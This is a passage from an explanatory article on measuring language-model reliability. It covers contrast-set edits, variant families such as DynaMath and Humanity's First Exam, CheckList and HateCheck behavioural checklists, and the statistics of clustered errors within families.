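DROP offers some evidence that edited items are not simply harder than the originals, because Gardner and colleagues recorded what kind of change each edit made. The model scored 67.5 on edits that added steps of reasoning, which ought to make a question harder. It scored only 47.3 on edits that rearranged events, for instance by swapping their dates or the order in which the passage mentions them. Those edits mostly remove a convenient pattern, since DROP's questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the passage.

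### How people did on the edited items

For four of the ten tests, Gardner and colleagues also gave at least 100 original items, and one edited version of each, to team members who hadn't written the edits.

| Test | People, original items | People, edited items | People's fall | Model's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
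| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

On the first three tests, people did almost as well on the edited items as on the originals. But on Quoref they lost 6.8 points, nearly half of what the model lost, so some of the edited Quoref items were probably harder or had faulty answers.

These scores are for single items, but the claim about models is based on whole families. The results don't include how often the same person got both items of a pair right, but the two accuracies set a minimum. On IMDb, people missed 5.7% of the originals and 6.1% of the edits. Even if every miss fell in a different pair, people got 88.2% of the pairs fully right, compared with 77.8% for BERT. The same calculation gives people at least 49.0% on ROPES, compared with 17.6% for the model. On PERSPECTRUM, it gives people at least 81.8%, compared with 78.8% for the model, but with samples of about 100 items, that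 difference could be due to chance.

People had a clear advantage on IMDb and ROPES, but the people tested were language researchers who had designed the study. The results also reflect how models were trained in 2020. Each model had trained on thousands of questions from the same source as the test, with the same accidental patterns. Current language models learn from a vast range of text, so we shouldn't expect them to fail in the same places or at the same rate.

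### Families written by a program

Gardner and colleagues preferred hand editing because an automatic edit that changes the answer also has to produce the new answer, which in most language tasks requires a model that can already do the task. Mathematics is an exception because a problem can be written as a short program that draws new numbers and calculates the new answer.

DynaMath, a 2024 test of maths questions with pictures, has 501 base questions. Each is a program that can change details such as the numbers, the shape of a graph or the type of function. Zou and colleagues generated ten variants of each question, 5,010 items in all, and ran 14 models on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, averaged 64.8% but got all ten variants right for only 35.3% of the questions.

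UGMathBench applies the same idea to text-only undergraduate mathematics. It has 5,062 problems in 16 subjects, with three randomised versions of each. Of the 23 models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini did best, answering all three versions correctly for 56.3% of the problems. That is well above the top score of 35.3% on DynaMath, but getting three versions right is much easier than getting ten right, and the two tests have different questions and different leading models.

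Some requests outside mathematics, such as "help me write a letter", have no single correct answer. Cao and colleagues used their worst-wording score to test ChatGPT and six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on such requests. The existing techniques they tried for improving prompts and making a model's answers more consistent did little to raise the worst score.

All of these models are now obsolete, and the mathematics was hard enough that a failure might only mean the model couldn't reliably do that kind of problem. Easy questions are a better test of reliability, because difficulty doesn't explain a strong model's failures on them.

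### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. Some questions are text only, and others include an image. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The test's name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge.

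Kelly and colleagues contrast these basic questions with much harder work that the same generation of models can do, including AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. They know of no earlier test that measures performance across both repeated attempts and related variants on basic text and image tasks.

They began with social media posts in which people had shared elementary mistakes by new models. From these they built a pilot set of 500 questions, sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow abilities, and wrote new questions for each. A base question had to satisfy three conditions:

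- It tests a single ability, so that a failure is easy to interpret.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1, and the testing took place in May and June 2026.
- Reviewers agree that it is simple to explain, that people can solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

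Work on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam produced 321 base questions, and the finished test uses 136 families covering 20 abilities. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has a base question and three variations, which change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic. New objects or a new layout can change the correct answer, so a model can't count on passing a family by giving the same answer every time.

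The test covered eighteen models, including leading models and smaller, faster ones. They had no web search and couldn't run code, so the scores reflect the models without tools. An assistant that can use code to enlarge part of a picture might do better in practice.

On a single attempt, the top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol with 97.3% and Gemini 4 Neon with 96.8%. The main score, *family pass^4*, applies the pass^k rule to whole families. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score, and Astra again led with 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

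### What a single miss costs

Faisal reports that the testers collected six responses to each question, although the score needs only four. The extra responses allow a better estimate. Under the usual pass^k formula, a model that gets one of its six responses to a question wrong scores only 1/3 on that question, because five of the 15 possible sets of four responses avoid the mistake:

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 1/3

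If the other three questions in the family are perfect, the family's score is 1/3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/3. One wrong response out of 24 has cost the model two-thirds of the credit for that family. Further misses cost less, because there is less left to lose:

| Wrong responses out of 24 | Credit for the family |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 1/3 (0.33) |
| Two, on different questions | 1/9 (0.11) |
| Two, on the same question | 1/15 (0.07) |
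| Three or more on the same question | 0 |

The published scores fit a formula that gives partial credit. If each family were scored only as a pass or a fail, every score would equal a whole number of families out of 136. Astra's 92.4% does not, since 125 families would be 91.9% and 126 would be 92.6%. The scores of 80.5%, 73.7% and 18.6% don't match whole numbers of families either. Faisal writes that Astra got every variant right in 92.4% of families, which is close but not exact.

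The formula also makes it possible to work out roughly how many families gave each model trouble. Astra lost 7.6% of the available credit, the equivalent of 10.3 families. A family with any miss in it loses at least two-thirds of its credit and at most all of it. So Astra's misses must lie in at least 11 families and at most 15. The same reasoning gives these ranges for the others:

| Model | Family pass^4 | Families with at least one miss |
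|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 11 to 15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 27 to 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 36 to 53 |
| Weakest model | 18.6% | 111 or more |

Astra therefore answered at least 121 of the 136 families without a mistake in 24 responses each. It gave 3,264 responses altogether, and its single-attempt score of 97.8% means that about 72 were wrong. If each of those had fallen in a different family, only 47% of the families would have been free of mistakes. Instead, they fell in at most 15 families, at an average of about five or six per family.

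Astra's remaining failures therefore seem to be concentrated in particular families rather than spread evenly across them. Within such a family, five or six misses could mean that the model nearly always fails one version and always solves the other three, or that it sometimes fails each of the four. Kelly and colleagues count both patterns as unreliable, but a user who tries again after a failure will often succeed in the second case and almost never in the first.

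### What the gap between best and worst means

Kelly and colleagues compare the main score with *family pass@4*, which is meant to measure what a model can do at its best. The top five models all score 100% on family pass@4. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap. Across the 18 models, it ranges from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 points.

Models may fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they don't use it consistently. The gap seems to favour the second explanation, but that depends on what a best-case score of 100% requires. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. If one right answer among the 16 is enough, a model could fail three of the four versions every time and still get full marks. A score of 100% would then be weak evidence of ability, because the model might be unable to solve the versions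 it got wrong.

If instead the model must solve each of the four versions at least once, 100% is a much stronger result. With six responses per question, a model that scores 100% could miss almost no question more than three times. Nearly all its failures would be on questions it sometimes gets right, so a large gap would reflect inconsistency.

The gap also combines run-to-run variation with trouble on particular versions, which a user may want to separate. Kelly and colleagues calculate pass^4 for each question on its own, which helps to do this. Suppose a model always solves three versions and never solves the fourth. Its average pass^4 for single questions is 75%, but its family score is zero, and improving run-to-run consistency would not raise that score.

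### Easy for whom?

Each base question was chosen because at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in a way that looked absurd. The questions are therefore not a random sample of what people ask, and Astra's 92.4% doesn't measure its success rate on everyday questions, which is probably higher.

However, the filter was loose. Five models made four attempts each, so a question had 20 chances to be missed. If every model had a 97% chance of answering it correctly on each attempt, it would still get through the filter nearly half the time. So the test contains some questions that were hard for earlier models and probably others that one of them missed by chance.

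Gardner and colleagues avoided this practice because it can tie a test to the weaknesses of particular models. Here, two of the five models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, Google's and Anthropic's models may face slightly more questions that they tend to get wrong. The effect could be small, and the later variations may reduce it.

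Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each base question in the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher, at 96% to 98%, though the comparison isn't exact because their figure also includes the variations. People also misread pictures and lose count, and these results don't support the idea that they find the questions trivial while models struggle.

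Selection also raised the 90.8% average. A question stayed in only if at least 75% of its raters got it right, so the average could not have fallen below 75%. The figure also measures one attempt at one question. A fair human comparison for family pass^4 would need people to answer four related questions correctly four times each, presumably without remembering their earlier answers. Gardner and colleagues' check on people had the same limitation, because it tested them on single items while the models had to complete whole families.

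How much a model's errors matter depends less on people's scores than on how the model is used. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most jobs that involve many steps. If every step must succeed and failures are independent, a model with 96% accuracy fails more than half of jobs with 17 or more steps, and a model with 98% accuracy fails more than half of those with 35 or more. Automated jobs can easily be that long, although an agent that checks its own work can recover from some mistakes.

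### Pictures cause most of the failures

Visual perception errors make up 73% of the wrong answers. In 31% of the wrong answers, the model misjudged a position, a direction or a path in an image, and in 23% it miscounted objects.

Part of the reason is that many of the questions include images. Rojas reports 316 questions with images, in 79 families, and 228 text-only questions, in 57 families. Questions with images make up 58% of the test but at least 73% of the wrong answers. On average, a question with an image produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as a text-only question.

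Text is also hard, at least for weaker models. Of the 136 families, 57 are text only, so a model that got all of those right and every family with images wrong would score 42%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, so it must have lost more than half of the credit available on text.

The abilities don't count equally towards the total either. Constraint satisfaction, where a model must follow an instruction that goes against its natural way of answering, has 13 families. Manipulating symbols by strict rules has eight, while general arithmetic has three and cause and effect has two. A model that has trouble with awkward formatting instructions loses much more than one that has trouble with simple sums. In a category with only two or three families, a single miss also changes the category's score a lot. Rojas reports that the error bars on the overall score come from resampling whole families, so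 they reflect a sample of 136 families rather than 544 unrelated questions.

Kelly and colleagues found that writing out a longer chain of reasoning before answering helps leading models much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. This is likely because a model can reread a written question and check each step against the exact words. If it has misjudged where an object is in a picture, further reasoning may just build on the mistake. Paying for more reasoning may therefore make answers about documents more reliable, but it will help much less with counting objects in photographs.

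These scores are likely to become outdated quickly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months, but gives no figures. To slow the effect of training on the questions, Google DeepMind has released only 112 of them and keeps the other 432 private. Until 15 December, it is also offering $50,000 in prizes for new everyday questions that current models get wrong. If later editions include those questions, a lower score won't necessarily mean that models have become less reliable, because the questions will have been chosen to be hard for the models of late 2026.

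## What does a behavioural checklist measure?

A behavioural checklist separately measures how often a model fails at each behaviour on a list, such as understanding "not" or ignoring a typo. Humanity's First Exam also sorts its questions by ability, but it has only two or three families for some abilities. A checklist can have hundreds of cases for one behaviour, because a program writes many of them from templates.

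Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced the method as CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where testers often check a program's inputs and outputs without looking at its code.

### A grid for a sentiment classifier

A sentiment classifier labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. To test one, the tester draws a grid with capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities, including vocabulary, names, negation, the order of events, and who did what to whom.

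A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple texts with known labels, such as "I didn't love the food", which is negative. An *invariance test* changes a text in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another, and the model fails if its prediction changes. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If the tester adds "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive. Invariance tests and most directional tests don't need labels, so the tester can run them on ordinary tweets.

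A tester generates the cases from templates. In "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", the first slot might take "didn't" or "can't say I", the second "love" or "like", and the third "food", "flight" or "service". A program writes out every combination, which gives 12 sentences here and would give a thousand with ten entries per slot. To lengthen the lists, the tester has a language model suggest words for a blank, as in "I really ___ the flight", then sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral.

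This is part of the grid for Google's commercial classifier in late 2019, with the share of cases it failed:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Label "I despised that aircraft": 15.0% | Swap a neutral word, such as "the" for "our": 16.2% | Add a negative phrase: 34.6% |
| Names | Label simple sentences with names: 0.0% | Swap one place for another: 20.8% | No test |
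| Negation | Label "I didn't love the food": 76.4% | No test | No test |

The row for names shows why the columns are separate. The classifier made no mistakes on the simple sentences, yet a new place name changed its prediction for a fifth of real tweets.

A low failure rate can be misleading, though. As with answer agreement, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on invariance tests. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) found that some directional tests are also nearly impossible to fail. One test requires that putting "I used to think" before a statement doesn't raise the model's confidence. The tested model's average confidence was already 0.97 out of 1, so it had almost no room to rise. The paper adds that confidence is a poor stand-in for strength of feeling, since it can also be low because a sentence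 is ambiguous.

### What CheckList found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. These are the failure rates on five of the tests, in per cent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "The company is Australian" | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
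| Simple negation: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Late negation: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Change of mind: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| New place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The research models did badly on neutral sentences because their training data had only positive and negative labels. They did better than the commercial products on most of the other tests, even though the companies advertised these for social media and the tests used tweets about airlines.

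These failures were hard to predict from ordinary accuracy. BERT was right on 91.5% of the film reviews that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the late-negation cases. A real review probably has other words that indicate its verdict, whereas the template sentences contain few other clues.

The other two tasks had similar gaps. BERT and RoBERTa had both beaten people at spotting duplicate questions on the website Quora. But BERT treated pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as duplicates 98.0% of the time. In reading comprehension, a larger BERT model was given text saying that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, then asked who the doctor was. It picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the sexes were reversed, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time.

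All these models are long obsolete, and their failure rates don't show how current ones would perform. The trials of the method itself remain more useful. The Microsoft team behind the sentiment product had already tested it extensively, but in about five hours with CheckList they found many bugs they hadn't known about. They also thought of tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, such as ones using hashtags like "#IHateYou". A checklist covers only what its writers think of, so passing every test doesn't show that a model handles anything else correctly.

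In a second trial, 18 people with experience of language software had two hours to write minimum functionality tests for BERT on the Quora task. They worked in three equal groups:

| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

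Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. With six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new rater gave nearly identical totals.

### HateCheck

In 2021, Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a checklist for software that detects hate speech. They chose its contents partly by interviewing 21 people who work on online hate at non-governmental organisations. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) reports that it contains 3,728 short texts in 29 functional tests, with each text labelled hateful or not. In CheckList's terms, all 29 tests are minimum functionality tests.

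Eighteen of the tests cover ways of expressing hate, including threats, slurs, disguised spellings and implied insults. The other 11 contain texts that look similar but are not hateful, such as "No [group] deserves to die" or a message that quotes hate speech to condemn it. These contrasting cases work like answer-changing edits.

Hate is rare in ordinary test data, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects it. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe two collections of tweets, 5.8% and 5.0% of which are hateful. The BERT classifiers that Röttger and colleagues trained on them were about 92% and 93% accurate, slightly less than a program that never flagged anything would have been. HateCheck was more informative. Wang and Song recount in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) that such classifiers misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other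 groups.

Prompted language models have a different profile. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 missed 5% of hateful slurs but wrongly flagged 94% of the messages that quoted hate to oppose it. Mistral wrongly flagged fewer of those messages (77%) but missed more of the slurs (39%).

Wang and Song ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four inexpensive models from Chinese companies. All four did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful texts and accuracy on non-hateful ones) between 95.3% and 96.6%. The weakest overall, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still got 84% of the quoted counter-speech right.

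HateCheck also contains ready-made item families. In 421 of its templates, the same sentence appears in seven versions with the same label, each naming a different group: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Hy4 Preview gave different verdicts on versions of the same sentence in 10.5% of the hateful templates, and MiniMax did so in 0.9%, although Hy4 had the higher balanced accuracy.

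Most of Hy4's inconsistency concerned women. It missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups. DeepSeek Flash's gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike, but treated the same sentence about trans people as hate towards a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, though a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its answer.

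Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet Hy4's gap for women narrowed only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In some of the new misses, Hy4's output included the explanation that immigrants were not on the list of protected groups.

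Some failed cases reflect disagreement about what counts as hate speech rather than a lack of ability. All four models got the same 26 texts wrong, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of other targets outside HateCheck's protected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels abuse as hateful only if it attacks a protected group, while the models use a broader definition.

For some behaviours, a short text may not have a single right label. HateCheck includes slurs that a community has reclaimed for its own use and labels them non-hateful. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested moderation systems and older general-purpose models on 300 real posts containing slurs, each judged by at least five members of the community concerned. No system reliably agreed with the community, but the members also disagreed among themselves, and a pass-or-fail cell cannot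 record this disagreement.

### Newer suites

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extends HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 22 functional tests in each. Local experts used national legislation to choose the protected groups. Of the 12 models tested, OpenAI's o3, now an old model, did best in all four languages. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. Most models handled direct threats and slurs easily. Counter-speech was the hardest category, and negated hate was also difficult.

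Ng and colleagues also had a language model write 19,802 extra cases. Native speakers who checked a sample judged that only 47% of the Indonesian cases and 70% of the Thai ones tested the intended behaviour. If a checklist cell is filled with such cases, its failure rate may be precise but measure something other than the behaviour named in its label.

Other researchers have carried the approach beyond hate speech. *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* tests models on several tasks for each of several variations of a maths problem. Racharak et al. (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, build on CheckList to test models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. *AutoTestForge* (2025) automates the testing and identifies two weaknesses in CheckList: good templates are hard to design, and separate cells don't capture how capabilities interact. A model might handle negation and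 changes over time separately but fail on a sentence that combines them.

### Why the total depends on the weights

A grid of results doesn't determine a single overall score, which is what people who compare models usually want. Even a single cell is an average over different tests. Google's classifier failed between 39.6% and 100% of cases on different negation tests, so its overall failure rate for negation depends on which tests are included.

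The five tests in the 2020 table are enough to reverse a ranking. If they all count equally, RoBERTa fails less often than Microsoft's classifier. But suppose an airline receives mostly factual messages, so it gives half the weight to the neutral test and divides the rest equally among the other four:

| Weighting | Microsoft | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal tests | 33.4% | 21.8% |
| Half on the neutral test | 20.9% | 44.3% |

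Neither total is wrong. A company that mainly wants to catch complaints might prefer RoBERTa, while the airline should prefer Microsoft's classifier.

Adding up all the cases still weights the test types, by how many cases the templates happened to produce. According to Luz de Araujo and Roth, CheckList's sentiment suite has about 68,000 minimum functionality cases, 9,000 directional ones and 8,000 invariance ones, so the first type makes up 80% of a pooled total. If model A fails 10% of the minimum functionality cases and 30% of each of the other two types, while model B fails 20% and 10%, then A has the lower pooled failure rate, at 14% to B's 18%. If the three types count equally, B has the lower rate, at 13% to A's 23%.

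A program that flagged every text as hateful would pass 18 of HateCheck's 29 functional tests, or 62%. It would score 77% on the cases from the 421 shared templates, because most of those cases are hateful. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, which best reflects its inability to tell hateful text from other text.

Breaking results down by group can mislead in the same way. Another of Wang and Song's models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful texts about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But eight of the 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. The model does seem to have trouble with reclaimed slurs, but most of the apparent difference between groups came from the different mix of test items for each group.

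Publishing the whole grid is safest. If a decision requires a total, the tester should choose weights that fit the intended use before seeing any results.

### Checklists for marking one response

In AI testing, "checklist" can also mean a list of criteria that an AI judge uses to mark a single response. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a method for training models, a language model writes a new list for each prompt, usually with five to eight items. For a request to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", good items check the number of bullets, the topic and the banned word. "Is the response engaging?" is a bad item because the user didn't ask for that.

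A behavioural checklist measures how a model handles one kind of input across many cases. A checklist for a single request measures how well one response meets that request, so a high mark on it does not show whether the model would do as well if the request changed slightly.

*Mr.LHDR* (2026) tests AI systems on long research tasks, using an AI judge to check each conclusion that a task requires along the way. Across 2,550 runs by 25 systems, 56.6% of these conclusions lacked support. Runs with more required conclusions count for more in that figure, so the paper warns against comparing it with the scores for individual systems. In 88.1% of runs, at least one conclusion lacked support.

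### Does training on a checklist help with anything else?

A developer who finds a cell where the model does badly may want to train it on similar cases. In a 2022 study, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on parts of HateCheck and tested it on the parts they had left out. It improved on unseen functional tests and on unseen groups. But when they left out a whole class of related tests, such as everything involving negation, training brought no improvement on that class. Training also made BERT worse on ordinary tweets.

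One of the tweets, a request for a scholarship written with a space between every letter, suggests why. Before the training, the model gave a 98% probability that the tweet was harmless, and afterwards 1%. In HateCheck, spaced-out letters always disguise hate, so the model had probably learned that odd spacing means hate.

Their 2023 study covered three tasks, again with BERT models. The scores below combine the pass rate on the checklist with performance on the ordinary test, so a model needs both to do well:

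| Task and training | Ordinary test | Combined: trained behaviours | Combined: untrained behaviours | Combined: untrained capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: ordinary data only | 91.7 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Sentiment: then checklist | 82.3 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| Sentiment: then both | 90.8 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Reading: ordinary data only | 84.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Reading: then checklist | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
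| Reading: then both | 83.4 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

The models in the first row of each task had no checklist training, so their combined score is the same in every column. In sentiment analysis, much of the gain carried over to untrained behaviours, and some to whole untrained capabilities. In reading comprehension, the gain was 22 points on trained behaviours but less than one point on untrained ones, and the score for untrained capabilities fell.

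The collapse to 3.8 came from models that had learned a shortcut. Some answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage or a full stop. A typo in the question doesn't change such an answer, so it does well on invariance tests. The same models got nearly perfect marks on the minimum functionality tests, whose short template sentences they could evidently distinguish from real passages. Mixing ordinary examples into the training mostly prevented the shortcut.

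Training a model on one behaviour can make it worse at the opposite behaviour. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on only one of these patterns may give both the same label, and so fail every case of the other.

Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods of the time. Current language models may generalise better. But if a developer has trained a model on checklist cases, fresh cases from the same templates can't show whether the model has improved more widely. To find out, the tester has to leave entire capabilities out of the training and rerun the ordinary test.

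## How much of a low family score is ordinary error or chance?

A model that gets 90% of items right will usually get every item right in fewer than 90% of families, even if no variant gives it special trouble. Suppose a test has 100 families of four items, and the model misses 40 of the 400 items. Its all-correct score is 60% if every miss falls in a different family, and 90% if the misses fill ten families completely. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected score is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%.

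In general, with M variants in each family and a mean accuracy of p, the all-correct score S must satisfy

max(0, 1 − M(1 − p)) ≤ S ≤ p

The limits are the two extremes in the example: every miss in a different family, or all the misses packed into families that fail completely. With independent errors and equally hard variants, S = p^M. These are the figures for a model with a mean accuracy of 90%:

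| Variants per family | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81.0% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 16 | 0% | 18.5% | 90% |

The same model could therefore score 81% on pairs and 35% on families of ten without coping any worse with the variants.

### When errors cluster

Independence is a poor description of most real results, because some problems are harder than others and a model that misses one version of a hard problem will probably miss the next. *Within-family correlation*, written ρ, measures this clustering. For pairs with equally hard variants, it enters the score directly:

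S = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

At ρ = 0 this equals the result for independent items, and at ρ = 1 it equals p, because the model then gets either both items right or both wrong.

For larger families, a common choice is the *beta-binomial model*. It gives each family its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1), and treats the answers within the family as independent once that chance is fixed. The all-correct score is then a product of M factors, with r running from 0 to M − 1:

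S = Πᵣ [p(1 − ρ) + rρ] / [1 − ρ + rρ]

Each factor is the chance that the model gets the next variant right, given that it got all the earlier ones right. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the first four factors are 0.90, 0.95, 0.967 and 0.975. They rise because a run of successes suggests the family is easy. Their product is 80.6%, well above the 65.6% for independent errors.

| Within-family correlation | Pairs | Families of four | Families of ten |
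|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 65.6% | 34.9% |
| 0.2 | 82.8% | 72.9% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 80.6% | 74.0% |
| 0.8 | 88.2% | 86.5% | 84.5% |

Published family scores that look alarming can be much higher than independent errors would produce. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered all ten variants correctly in 35.3% of DynaMath's families. Its mean accuracy was 64.8%, so independent errors would have produced a score of only 1.3% (0.648¹⁰). A within-family correlation of about 0.55 would account for the difference. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of sets, compared with about 70% if the answers were independent.

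### The same question ten times

Results from repeated attempts at one prompt can cluster even more strongly. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each was true. They counted an answer as right if it matched the published finding. In 2025, using GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT got about 80% of the answers right. It was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, compared with the 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, expected if errors were independent.

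| Right answers out of ten | Observed | Independent errors | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 72.9% | 10.7% | 73.0% |
| Four to nine | 9.2% | 89.2% | 8.7% |
| One to three | 4.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| None | 13.9% | less than 0.001% | 13.7% |

A correlation of 0.85, which means that the model nearly always gives the same answer to a given hypothesis, closely reproduces the observed pattern. The model was wrong all ten times more often than it contradicted itself, which it did on only 13.2% of the hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues emphasise that more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, and conclude that the output is unreliable, but about half of those hypotheses got ten wrong answers out of ten.

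The clustering also seems to come partly from the hypotheses themselves. GPT-3.5 had answered the same set in 2024, and the two models' scores on individual hypotheses correlated at 0.77.

A high all-correct score doesn't require much knowledge here either. The 2025 model was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the studies had failed to support, because it tended to answer "true". Even if it got every supported hypothesis right, at least about 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported for its overall accuracy to reach 80%. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been right all ten times on at least about 76% of the hypotheses, compared with the model's 72.9%.

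### Relative consistency

Accuracy limits the all-correct score, so a tester may want to know whether a model's score is high or low for its accuracy. Johnson and Marasović propose a measure of this called *relative consistency*. It is the share of all possible arrangements of the model's right answers across the test that would complete no more families than the model did.

For n pairs and a right answers, there are C(2n, a) possible arrangements. The number that complete exactly c pairs is

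m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

The first term counts the ways to choose the c complete pairs, which account for 2c of the right answers. The second counts the ways to choose which of the other pairs get one right answer each, and the third counts the ways to choose the right item in each of those pairs. Relative consistency is the sum of m over every possible number of complete pairs up to the model's own, divided by C(2n, a).

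In the toy test from the first section, with five pairs and seven right answers, the right answers can be arranged in C(10, 7) = 120 ways. Of these, 10 × 1 × 8 = 80 give two complete pairs and 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 give three, and no other number is possible. The model with three complete pairs has a relative consistency of 100%. The model with two has 80/120, or 67%, although its family score is the lowest possible at its accuracy.

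Relative consistency can rank models in the opposite order from both accuracy and the all-correct score. In Johnson and Marasović's example with 100 pairs, one model gets 65% of items and 45% of pairs right, and another gets 75% and 55%. Their relative consistencies are 93.0% and 37.1%. If each model's right answers were spread over the items at random, the first would get about 42 pairs right on average and the second about 56, so the first got slightly more pairs than expected and the second slightly fewer. Johnson and Marasović agree that the second model is the better one to use, but they intend the measure for comparing how much different training methods incline a model to get whole pairs right.

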